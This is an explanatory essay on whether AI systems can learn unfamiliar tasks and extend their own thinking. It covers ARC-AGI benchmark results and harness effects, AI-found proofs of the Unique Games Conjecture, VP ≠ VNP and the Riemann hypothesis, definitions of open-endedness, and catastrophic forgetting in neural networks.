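Most definitions of general intelligence require a system to learn things its developers never prepared it for, and the ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure that ability. Chollet published the first version in 2019, alongside his measure of intelligence. ARC Prize, a foundation he later co-founded, now runs the series. Each task follows its own rule, so a test-taker has to work out the rule on the spot instead of recalling the answer. The tasks rely on early-childhood concepts such as counting small numbers and telling inside from outside.

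If step 2 is right and training fixes what a model can do, models should fail the ARC-AGI tests no matter how well they do on law exams, and for several years they did fail them.

### Puzzles made of coloured grids

In versions 1 and 2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, and has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker then has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. Suppose that in the first pair, a grid with a large blue shape and a short red line turns into a grid with only the blue shape. The rule might be to keep whatever is blue. But in the second pair, a large green shape remains and a small blue one disappears, so the rule is more likely to be "keep the biggest shape". Real puzzles are usually harder, but they require the same kind of guessing and checking.

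People took about 30 seconds on average to solve a version 1 puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report by the tests' designers, the ARC Prize Foundation. The program that won the first competition, in 2020, tried enormous numbers of combinations of hand-written operations and solved only about 20% of the puzzles. Language models that answer without first reasoning also did badly, and still did in March 2026. The breakthrough came in late 2024 with OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3.

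Version 2, released in March 2025, has puzzles that combine several rules and take people about five minutes each. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%, at $0.20 per puzzle. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had reached 98.5% on version 1 and 95.8% on version 2, according to the score table in ARC Prize's *Results*.

However, some of this success may come from practice. The test's files store each colour as a number, and the ARC Prize Foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle without naming the test or explaining the numbers. The model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which matches the test's colour code, so its training data must have included a lot of ARC material. A developer could also get a model to generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, and train on the reasoning that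 led to correct answers. The foundation believes something like this has happened, whether or not anyone intended it. A model with that much practice has much less to work out during the test.

### Games without instructions

Version 3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. The grid changes only when the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player had to discover earlier.

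In the game cd82, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. A pattern in the top-left corner shows what the player has to reproduce. Someone who knows this can turn the container the right way, dip it and repeat, but a new player first has to discover that the container turns, that its direction determines where the paint goes, and that the pattern in the corner is the goal.

There are 135 games, 25 of which are public. ARC Prize tests commercial models on another 55, which it calls "semi-private" because the games pass through the developers' servers and could leak. It uses the last 55 for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones, and the designers made them different so that practising on the public games would help less.

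To set a human standard, ARC Prize recruited 486 members of the public and had ten people try each game. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. If the baseline is h and an AI takes a actions, the AI's score for the level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25% for the level. One that takes ten times as many would get 1%, though ARC Prize stops runs at five times the baseline to save money. Thinking doesn't count as an action. Later levels count for more, with level 5 worth five times as much as level 1. No game can score above 100%, and the final score is the average over all games.

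A low score can therefore mean almost total failure. In a game with five levels, matching the baseline on the first level and failing the rest earns 1/15, or 6.7%. A system that did this in about one game in fifteen and failed every level of the others would score 0.43% overall.

The human score on version 3 is also a higher standard than the average person's performance. A score of 100% means doing about as well as a typical person who succeeded. At launch, ARC Prize (2026) announced that humans scored 100% and frontier AI 0.26%, but a game qualified for the test if just two of its ten testers finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%.

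### How the early models failed

Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the four leading models that ARC Prize tested at the launch, with a score of 0.50%. In the spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize reviewed 160 of their recorded games and reasoning traces to find out why they scored so low. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three kinds of failure.

The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out what that meant for the game. By its fourth move in the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified the key that rotates the container, and by its sixth, the key that dips it. It never combined them into a plan for copying the pattern, and it scored zero.

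Another was to mistake a new game for an old one. The models explained what they saw in terms of Tetris, Frogger, Pong and many other games from their training data, then wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply. GPT-5.5 thought a game about combining keys was Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball. We would expect this kind of mistake if step 2 were right.

Models also won levels without correctly identifying their rules. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves even though it wrongly treated a click as teleporting its character. The second level required pushing objects into matching shapes. The model kept clicking on the targets and never recovered, repeating a routine that no longer served its purpose, like the wasp that keeps inspecting her burrow.

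GPT-5.5 had a different weakness from Opus. It often came up with the right idea but dropped it and went back to guessing what sort of game it was playing. ARC Prize attributed this to difficulty compressing observations into a theory. OpenAI later found that the test had been erasing its models' reasoning, a simpler explanation for at least part of such behaviour.

### Why the same model got 62.7% and 99.9%

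While it plays, a model can learn a game only from what the harness puts back into its input. After GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% in July, OpenAI found that ARC Prize's standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, which about 42 frames of 4,096 cells each would fill.

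OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One kept the reasoning from earlier turns, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

Chollet accepted these settings as fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but not general settings available to every customer. From September, ARC Prize reported scores from both its standard harness and a "provider adapter" that uses the developer's own way of managing context. The table shows results on the semi-private games. The November standard-harness scores come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*.

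| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives scores for different amounts of reasoning. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% at the highest setting and 17.5% at the "low" setting. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning switched off. This is probably because the model has to work out much of the game again on each turn in the standard harness, so extra reasoning helps a lot, whereas with the adapter it remembers the game.

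TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.78%, although the scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with GPT-5.6's 7.78%, which is still a very large jump. But TNW's title overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 reached only 38.3% with similar settings, and on easier games, so most of the difference between that and 99.9% must come from the model.

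ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to beat the games in the standard harness by choosing for itself what to write down. That is reasonable to test, but it measures note-taking as well as learning, since a person who forgot every thought between moves would also find these games hard.

### How Astra played

At its highest reasoning setting and with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. On average, it used 51.7% fewer actions per level. Once leading models understood how a game worked, they generally played it about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected a gap in efficiency between people and AI to remain even after AI could finish the games.

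The comparison somewhat favors Astra. ARC Prize paid its testers $5 for each game they solved but nothing for saving moves, and asked them to stop after about 20 minutes. The testers also had no scratch pad, while Astra could think at length between moves without lowering its score. Still, the number of actions is a good measure of how much experience of a game a player needs before winning it, and Astra did better than the people on that measure.

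ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise and compact compared with those of other models. In one game, with coloured parts that grow and shrink, Astra developed a shorthand in which "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" was a plan for changing the parts with colour numbers 8 and 10. In another, it wrote "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to record its character's position, what it was carrying and which way it faced. Other models had done similar things. The Decoder reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had turned games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections.

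When ARC Prize put Astra in a harness that let it run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for predicting where the patrols would go. It also wrote one to check its predictions against what happened. The later tools built on the earlier ones, which is self-extension on a small scale. But the shorthand borrows heavily from ordinary algebra and programming, so it is closer to a new combination of existing ideas than to a fundamental invention like numerals.

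### Whether the harness does the learning

Astra wasn't the first system to get close to 100% on these games. In July, before its release, three entries on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* reported scores of 99% or more on the public games, using harnesses that their builders had designed for the purpose. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe another, called Schema. It has the model play like a physicist:

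1. The model decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter.
2. It writes the rules of the game as a program.
3. The harness tests the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, and the model revises the rules where they fail.
4. The model uses the program to plan its moves.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.3% in the standard harness. Its weights were the same in both cases, so the model could already work out most of these games in July but needed a better procedure to do it.

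There are good reasons to discount these scores, though. Schema replayed any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. The public games are also easier, and anyone building a harness can study them first. ARC Prize released a harness that gets 100% by replaying moves recorded from people, to show how little a perfect public score can mean. ARC Prize also reports that a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

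A replay harness leaves the model nothing to work out, while one like Schema supplies a method and the model still has to find the rules. A course in experimental method helps a scientist in the same way, and we don't usually credit the course with the scientist's discoveries. But a system that needs people to supply the method is less self-sufficient than one that thinks of it unprompted, as Astra did when it wrote a program to check its own predictions.

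The foundation's 2026 competition is a better guide than the public games because entrants can't see the games their systems will play. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, using an open model on a single chip with no internet connection. Its agents tried a few moves at a time, kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts, and did no training on the test games. The winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% in the final results, according to Faisal. A year earlier, the best entry in a preview competition scored 12.58% by learning which actions changed the screen and exploring as widely as it could.

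### Practice, size and cost

Developers may also have generated thousands of similar games and trained their models on them, much as ARC Prize suspects they did with the puzzles. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI did this for Astra, but the scores don't rule it out. Such training couldn't have included the rules of the private games, but it could have taught a general skill of working out unfamiliar games. Many of the human testers presumably had that skill too, from years of playing games. If Astra learned it in training, its score shows that it can learn new games but is much weaker evidence that it can learn a new job.

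Some smaller models do well on the puzzles and very badly on the games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on version 1, 81.7% on version 2 and 2.55% on version 3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89.0%, 61.3% and 2.82%. These models may have had more practice on puzzles, or the games may need extra skills, since a player has to decide what to try and keep track of what happened. The harness probably matters too, since Frieder's compressed open model did far better than either with a harness built for the games.

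People are also much cheaper. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus the $5 if they solved it, so Astra cost roughly 20 times as much as a successful person. The foundation also estimates that a human brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of energy per game, but an energy cost isn't comparable with the commercial price of running Astra. The price gap may not last long, because one of the community entries scored 99% on the 25 public games for $400, or $16 per game, which is close to what the testers earned.

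### From closed games to ARC-AGI-4

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues argued that AI reasoning depends on what a model already knows, in a way that human reasoning does not. They thought AI could reliably automate a task only if the training data covered the subject well and the task gave feedback that a program could check. Astra's results are hard to reconcile with the first condition, unless the data can be said to cover games whose particular rules it did not contain. Training may have made Astra familiar with the games' elements, such as mazes, mirrors and moving objects, but people also know these before they play, and the designers chose them for that reason.

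The strict claim that models can't learn anything outside their training is therefore false. Astra learned the rules and goals of unfamiliar games with fixed weights and no instructions, and needed less experience than most people who succeeded. That ability doesn't fit the comparison with a beaver's instinct. A defender of step 2 can still make the narrower claim that models learn only where someone has set a clear goal and a signal shows when they reach it. The result doesn't rule out Chollet and colleagues' second condition either, because each game signals when a level is over.

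ARC Prize similarly calls Astra's result a major milestone and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It said at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system is AGI. Every game has fixed, predictable rules and a definite end, unlike most of what people do. According to TNW, Mike Knoop, the foundation's other co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

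The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe its theme as open-ended innovation. It will be difficult to score because nobody can write an answer key for ideas that don't exist yet. In the first three versions, the person who designed each task knew the solution in advance, so a program could check the result.

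## Open-ended thinking: new concepts, problems and proofs

Step 3 of the argument claims that human thought extends itself without any limit that anyone could state in advance. The physicist David Deutsch defended this view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he called people "universal explainers".

General-purpose computers differ in speed and storage but not in what they can compute, and Deutsch thinks explaining works the same way. He argues that if some part of the world could never be explained, events there could affect the part we think we understand, so our explanations of that part would be unreliable too. Believing in such a region would, in his view, be no better than believing in magic. He concludes that people can understand anything that can be understood, and that another mind could outdo ours only in speed and memory.

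This argument gives better support to the claim that the world has explanations than to the claim that people can find them all. A true explanation might depend on an idea that no human brain can form, or it might be too long for anyone to follow. Deutsch answers the problem of length by saying that people can write things down and use computers, so a finite brain needn't stop them. That seems right, since even a short program can keep printing prime numbers for ever if it has somewhere to store its working. But the same answer applies to a language model with fixed weights and a folder of notes, because it would be unfair to count external records as part of the thinker for people but not for machines.

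Most people also never invent a theory of anything, and some societies barely changed their tools for centuries. Deutsch replies that learning an existing idea takes creativity too, because a teacher can't copy an idea into a pupil's head. The pupil has to guess what the teacher means and then correct the guess. That may be so, but it is a lower standard than inventing a theory. If working out someone's meaning counts as creating knowledge, a model that works out a gardener's private codes from a page of notes has done something similar.

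In *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015), David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas argue that intelligence includes the process by which an agent and its goals take shape. Measures like Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence leave this process out, because they start with an agent, an environment and a reward already defined. A child picks up leaves, learns to tell them apart, and comes to care about differences she couldn't see before. She may end up wanting to be a botanist, but she didn't start with that goal. Weinbaum and Veitas's account is too broad to provide a test that one system passes and another fails, but it draws attention to where problems come from, which a list of solved problems doesn't show.

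Groups have the most impressive human record of open-ended thinking. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares culture to a ratchet, because each generation keeps most of what the last one worked out and can add to it. People with brains like ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone invented writing. Large, literate societies therefore achieved most of what step 3 describes, over a few thousand years. Their record shows no sign of a limit, but it can't rule one out because it is finite.

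### Novelty that an observer can learn from

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offered a formal definition. A system produces a series of things, which could be moves, designs or theorems. An observer who has seen the first t of them tries to predict number T, and ℓ(t, T) is the expected error. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

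- Novelty: for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). If the observer stops learning, the products eventually get harder to predict.
- Learnability: if t < t′ < T, then ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T). An observer who has seen more of the series predicts better.

Random noise fails on both counts. With a fair coin, the expected error (measured as −log₂ of the probability the observer gave to the actual result) is 1 bit for every toss, however many tosses the observer has seen. A program that prints the square numbers fails too, because nothing in the series is new to someone who has worked out the rule.

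Whether something is open-ended can depend on the observer. The digits of π aren't open-ended for someone who recognises them, because they are completely predictable, or for someone who doesn't, because they look like noise.

AlphaGo does better, because its moves surprised the best human players, who could then study them. Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed millions of moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, and found that the quality of their decisions rose markedly after AlphaGo appeared. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended for human observers, though only in one game. It probably couldn't stay open-ended forever, since Go has a finite number of positions and a player that had mastered them all would have nothing new to show people.

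Science fits the conditions as well as anything does. A physicist who knew only the work up to 1850 would have found the physics of 1930 much harder to predict than that of 1860, and one who knew the work up to 1920 would have predicted it better. But the conditions apply to the whole future, so no amount of history can prove that science meets them.

Hughes and colleagues argued in 2024 that the ingredients for an open-ended AI were in place but nobody had yet built one. They thought a model trained on fixed data couldn't keep producing novelty forever by itself. They also claimed that open-endedness is essential for *superhuman* intelligence. Step 4 is about general intelligence, so this claim supports it less than it might seem to.

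### From one Erdős problem to 372 results

Mathematics is a good place to look for novelty because experts know fairly well what nobody has proved. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called it the first historically significant proof from an AI model. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". It had used familiar tools in an area where people hadn't tried them.

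On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, sorted into 372 groups of results. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model solved roughly 9% of them. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computation as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. That is far too little for a blind search through possible proofs, so the model must have given correct new arguments a reasonable probability from the start.

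### The Unique Games Conjecture

One of the October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot posed in 2002. Suppose each person in a large group must wear one of k colours. Rules link pairs of people, and each rule matches every colour on one person with exactly one colour on the other. For example, if Ann wears red, Ben must wear blue, and if Ann wears blue, Ben must wear green. If some choice of colours obeys every rule, it is easy to find by trying each colour on Ann and following the rules from person to person.

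The problem gets much harder when a few of the rules conflict. Suppose that in some groups, a choice of colours obeys at least a fraction 1 − ε of the rules, while in the others, no choice obeys more than a fraction δ. Khot conjectured that for any small ε and δ, there is a number of colours k that makes it NP-hard to tell these two kinds of group apart. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as thousands of famous problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

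If the conjecture is true, improving even slightly on the guarantees of the standard methods for many problems is NP-hard. One such problem is splitting a network into two parts so that as many links as possible run between them. A fast method from the 1990s guarantees at least 87.8% of the maximum number of links, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard.

Proofs in this area usually need a code, which is a way of writing down a colour so that a test can catch cheating by reading only a few bits. The classic one, the long code, has one bit for every possible set of colours, recording whether the chosen colour is in that set, so ten colours need 1,024 bits. A noise test picks a set at random, changes a few of its members, and checks that the bits for the two sets agree. They nearly always agree if the bits correctly encode a colour.

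The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) published the messages that Moshkovitz, his wife, sent him on the night of the release. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test" and uses a recursive construction. The code was neither the long code nor the short code derived from it. Her description goes further than Bubeck's description of the May result. She knew the existing methods well and had no reason to exaggerate the achievement of a system that found a proof before she did.

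She was also scathing about the writing. Much of it didn't make sense to her, and many of the citations were irrelevant. When she asked OpenAI's Astra model what one part of the proof was for, it gave her a reasonable answer by combining claims from all over the paper. At that point, no human seems to have understood the argument, but a computer had verified each step in Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check.

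People had been getting close by other routes. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three researchers who had heard rumours of the AI proof and rushed to publish a milestone result of their own. Moshkovitz still suspects there is another proof that uses a code she considers more natural.

### Permanents and determinants

On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s. It concerns two formulas that look almost the same, the determinant and the permanent. For a 2 × 2 table of numbers with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a larger table, you multiply one number from each row, never using the same column twice, and add up the products for all the ways of doing this. In the determinant, half of the products get a minus sign.

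A 20 × 20 table has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. The minus signs allow a shortcut that computes the determinant in roughly 20³, or 8,000, steps. The best known methods for the permanent need on the order of 2²⁰ steps, about a million, and the number roughly doubles with each extra row. Valiant conjectured that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications, meaning no fixed power of the number of rows n, is enough to compute the permanent.

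Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives Anthropic's bound as 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c. This equals n^(c(log n)^(1/3)), which outgrows every polynomial because its exponent increases without limit, though extremely slowly. If c were 1, the exponent would be only 3 for a table with 134 million rows. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, and both are far below 2ⁿ, so the proofs settle Valiant's question without showing how hard the permanent is.

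Researchers in geometric complexity theory had spent years applying advanced algebraic geometry to the question, so it was a surprise that Anthropic's proof uses almost none of it. The proof adapts a tool that Volker Strassen developed for studying matrix multiplication to split the problem into two cases, and finishes one of them by diagonalization. Diagonalization builds something that differs from every item on a list by making it differ from the first item in one place, from the second in another, and so on. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls this "the oldest trick in the book", though he describes the preceding compression as highly nontrivial. Both proofs come with Lean versions. This looks more like a brilliant combination of known ideas than the creation of a new one, but the same is true of many great human proofs.

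### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis involved much more human guidance. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. In simple terms, the number of primes up to n stays about as close to its expected value as it would if each whole number x were prime by chance, with probability 1/ln x (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). For n = 1,000,000, these probabilities add up to about 78,630. There are actually 78,498 primes, so the error is about 130, well below √n = 1,000.

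In August 2026, an Anthropic staff member simply asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed but, in the attempt, improved a longstanding bound on the share of the zeta function's zeros that obey the hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician behind the later successful attempt, took a more active part. He had been interested in the problem since he was a student, and MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November.

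Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea. The claimed proof builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler relative of the hypothesis. A polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, counting repeated roots as often as they repeat. So if you can build one in which each of N points is a root m times over, N can't exceed D/m. Repeated roots have no obvious counterpart for whole numbers, so Claude suggested imitating them with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Theta lifts are decades old, but using a chain of them for this purpose was new.

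The result is about 17 million lines of Lean code with no comments. A prose draft ran past 250,000 pages, which would take about 17 years to read at 40 pages a day. Alpöge says he hasn't mastered large parts of the argument. The programs that checked and accepted the proof also compared its conclusion with the definition of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. This ruled out the possibility that the code proved an easier statement with the same name.

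On the day of the announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. Readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within about eight hours, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months.

### If people pose the problems and machines check the answers

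People chose all three of these problems, and a program could tell whether each answer was right. A defender of the comparison with instinct can cite both facts, but they aren't enough to defend step 2. Most mathematicians spend most of their time on questions that other people asked. Moshkovitz spent years on Khot's conjecture, and nobody would say that she was acting on instinct. A checker can reject a bad proof but can't suggest a good one. If the results depended mostly on the checker, one would expect billions of failed attempts per result, but the October model needed a few hours.

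The reply does give a good reason not to extend the result too far. Mathematics has unusually clear questions and reliable checks, which also make it especially well suited to reinforcement learning. Success there doesn't show that a model could find the right theory of inflation, a subject on which experts can look at the same evidence for decades and still disagree.

Even in mathematics, incomplete checking can fail. By late November, Aaronson knew of no AI result with a Lean certificate that had needed retraction, though several without one had. A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof it accompanies, in which case checking it doesn't verify the written argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, whose paper Torres summarises, showed that this is true of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

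The reply is right that solving a problem and choosing one are different abilities, and there is far less evidence for the second. Claude's result in August is a small example of choosing, since nobody had asked it to improve that bound, although doing so was already a recognised goal in the field. Models constantly choose intermediate questions while they work on a proof, and there is some evidence that they can choose good experiments in AI research. None of this is comparable to what Khot did in 2002, when he picked out a statement that nobody could prove and that turned out to organise much of a field.

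Knowing which questions will lead somewhere is harder than producing many of them. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti, a program that generated conjectures about networks, and mathematicians including Erdős found some of them worth working on. People often learn only decades later whether a question was fruitful, so a great question that a model produced in October 2026 might not be recognized yet.

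Deciding what answer to expect is also a choice, though a less visible one. The Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thought that people had made little progress on Erdős's unit-distance problem partly because they believed the conjecture. Most of the difficulty was in deciding to look for a counterexample.

### Whether the proofs contain new concepts

As early as 1976, Douglas Lenat described a program called AM that formed new mathematical concepts. It started with basic ideas about sets and a few hundred rules of thumb for finding interesting variations on them. It arrived at numbers, then multiplication, then primes, and it conjectured that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which Christian Goldbach had suggested in 1742. It then stopped finding good new concepts, because its rules of thumb suited sets better than numbers and it couldn't write good new ones. Lenat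 later concluded that much of its success had come from the programming language he used, in which small changes to a definition often happened to produce meaningful mathematics.

AM is a useful comparison because it did extend its own concepts for a while, but each addition made the next one harder. So it matters whether people or machines will use the new code in the Unique Games proof for something else, and after two months it is too early to tell.

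There are early signs that people can learn from AI's mathematics, which is the second half of Hughes and colleagues' definition. Human mathematicians substantially improved on the unit-distance result within weeks. AI had proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis before the full proof, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts had worked through the earlier proof by October. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for a classic problem, finding the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. They said AI had generated the main ideas, which they then checked, simplified and clarified.

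The full Riemann proof is the opposite case so far. It is about as novel as mathematics gets, but someone who studied it for a month might be no better at predicting what comes next. Alpöge expects people to simplify it enormously.

Some experts think the next great problem will need more than this. P versus NP is, roughly, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow wrote that it needs new techniques "that AI won't come up with on its own". A month later, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he compared setting language models on the problem to getting many cavemen to work together on reaching the Moon.

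He may be right about the difficulty. But he doesn't expect people to find a proof in his lifetime either, so his doubt is no evidence of a limit that applies only to AI. One of his readers objected that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematical research in months, and that people have often solved problems that looked hopeless a few centuries earlier. Fortnow has admitted that as late as 2022 he didn't imagine that AI would find proofs for him within five years, and many others didn't foresee it either.

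### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis has proposed a test that comes closer to measuring step 3. Researchers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911, then see whether it can come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The model couldn't recall the theory, because it wouldn't be in the training data. Unlike with most tests of invention, researchers could compare the result with a known answer.

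How hard it would be for a model to rediscover general relativity depends a great deal on what its training data contains. By 1911 Einstein had published the idea that a person in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration, which started him toward the theory. The mathematics of curved space was also in print. A model trained on both would still have to see that they belong together, which took Einstein several years and the help of his friend Marcel Grossmann.

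The prompt matters just as much. If it asks for a theory of gravity that agrees with special relativity, the person writing it has already chosen the problem. A harder version would ask what is wrong with the physics of 1911, and the hardest would give the model a library and no question. Only the last two test whether the model can choose a question worth asking, and almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed them.

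A few groups have trained models on old texts. In 2026 Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a model with 13 billion weights trained on English text published before 1931. When shown example programs in Python, a computer language that dates from 1991, it wrote a few very simple ones, mostly by making small changes to the examples. It had therefore learned something absent from its training, though this is a long way from developing new physics.

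If such a model failed the Einstein test, that might only mean the model was weak, because much less text survives from before 1911 than a leading model trains on today, and scanned pages are full of errors. If it passed, the answer might have been in its training data. Old books often carry modern introductions, and archives get dates wrong, so the data could easily include a sentence about curved spacetime. Later training brings the same risk, because the people or models that write its examples know what Einstein discovered.

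## Lasting learning and self-improvement

The Einstein test measures whether a system can have one great idea. To extend itself in the sense of step 3, a system must also retain what it works out and build on it, and language models are bad at retaining what they work out. GPT-6 Astra can learn the rules of a strange game in fewer moves than most people, but playing the game doesn't change its weights.

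### Why the weights stay fixed

Some of the reasons are practical. A developer serves millions of people with copies of one set of weights, and a single chip handles many requests at once. If the model learned separately from each user, the developer would have to store a different version for everyone. Developers also test a model before releasing it, and the results are less informative if the model changes afterwards. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter, was posting racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016.

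The technical reason is that training a network on something new can erase what it learned before. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network sums that involved adding 1. When they then taught it sums that involved adding 2, it quickly began getting the earlier ones wrong. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and a network with only two weights can show how it happens.

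Suppose the network multiplies its two inputs by the weights a and b and adds the results. It has learned to output 2 for the inputs (1, 1), with a = 1 and b = 1. Now we train it to output 3 for the inputs (1, 0). Because the second input is zero, b doesn't affect the error, so training changes only a, which rises to 3. The network then outputs 4 for the old inputs. Setting a to 3 and b to −1 would have got both right, but training used only the error on the new example, which doesn't depend on whether the network still gets the old one right.

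Mixing old examples in with the new ones helps, but it means keeping the old data and paying to train on it again. A DeepMind team led by James Kirkpatrick tried protecting the important weights instead. Their 2017 method trains the network to reduce

L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where L_new is the error on the new task, θᵢ* is the value of weight i before the new training, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old skills depend on that weight. The constant λ sets how strongly to protect them. Weights that matter a lot become stiff, and the others can move freely.

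In 2025, Jessy Lin and others at Meta taught a model new facts by changing only the few parts of its memory that those facts activated unusually strongly. The model's score on a set of general-knowledge questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% after ordinary retraining. It learned the new facts about as well with either method.

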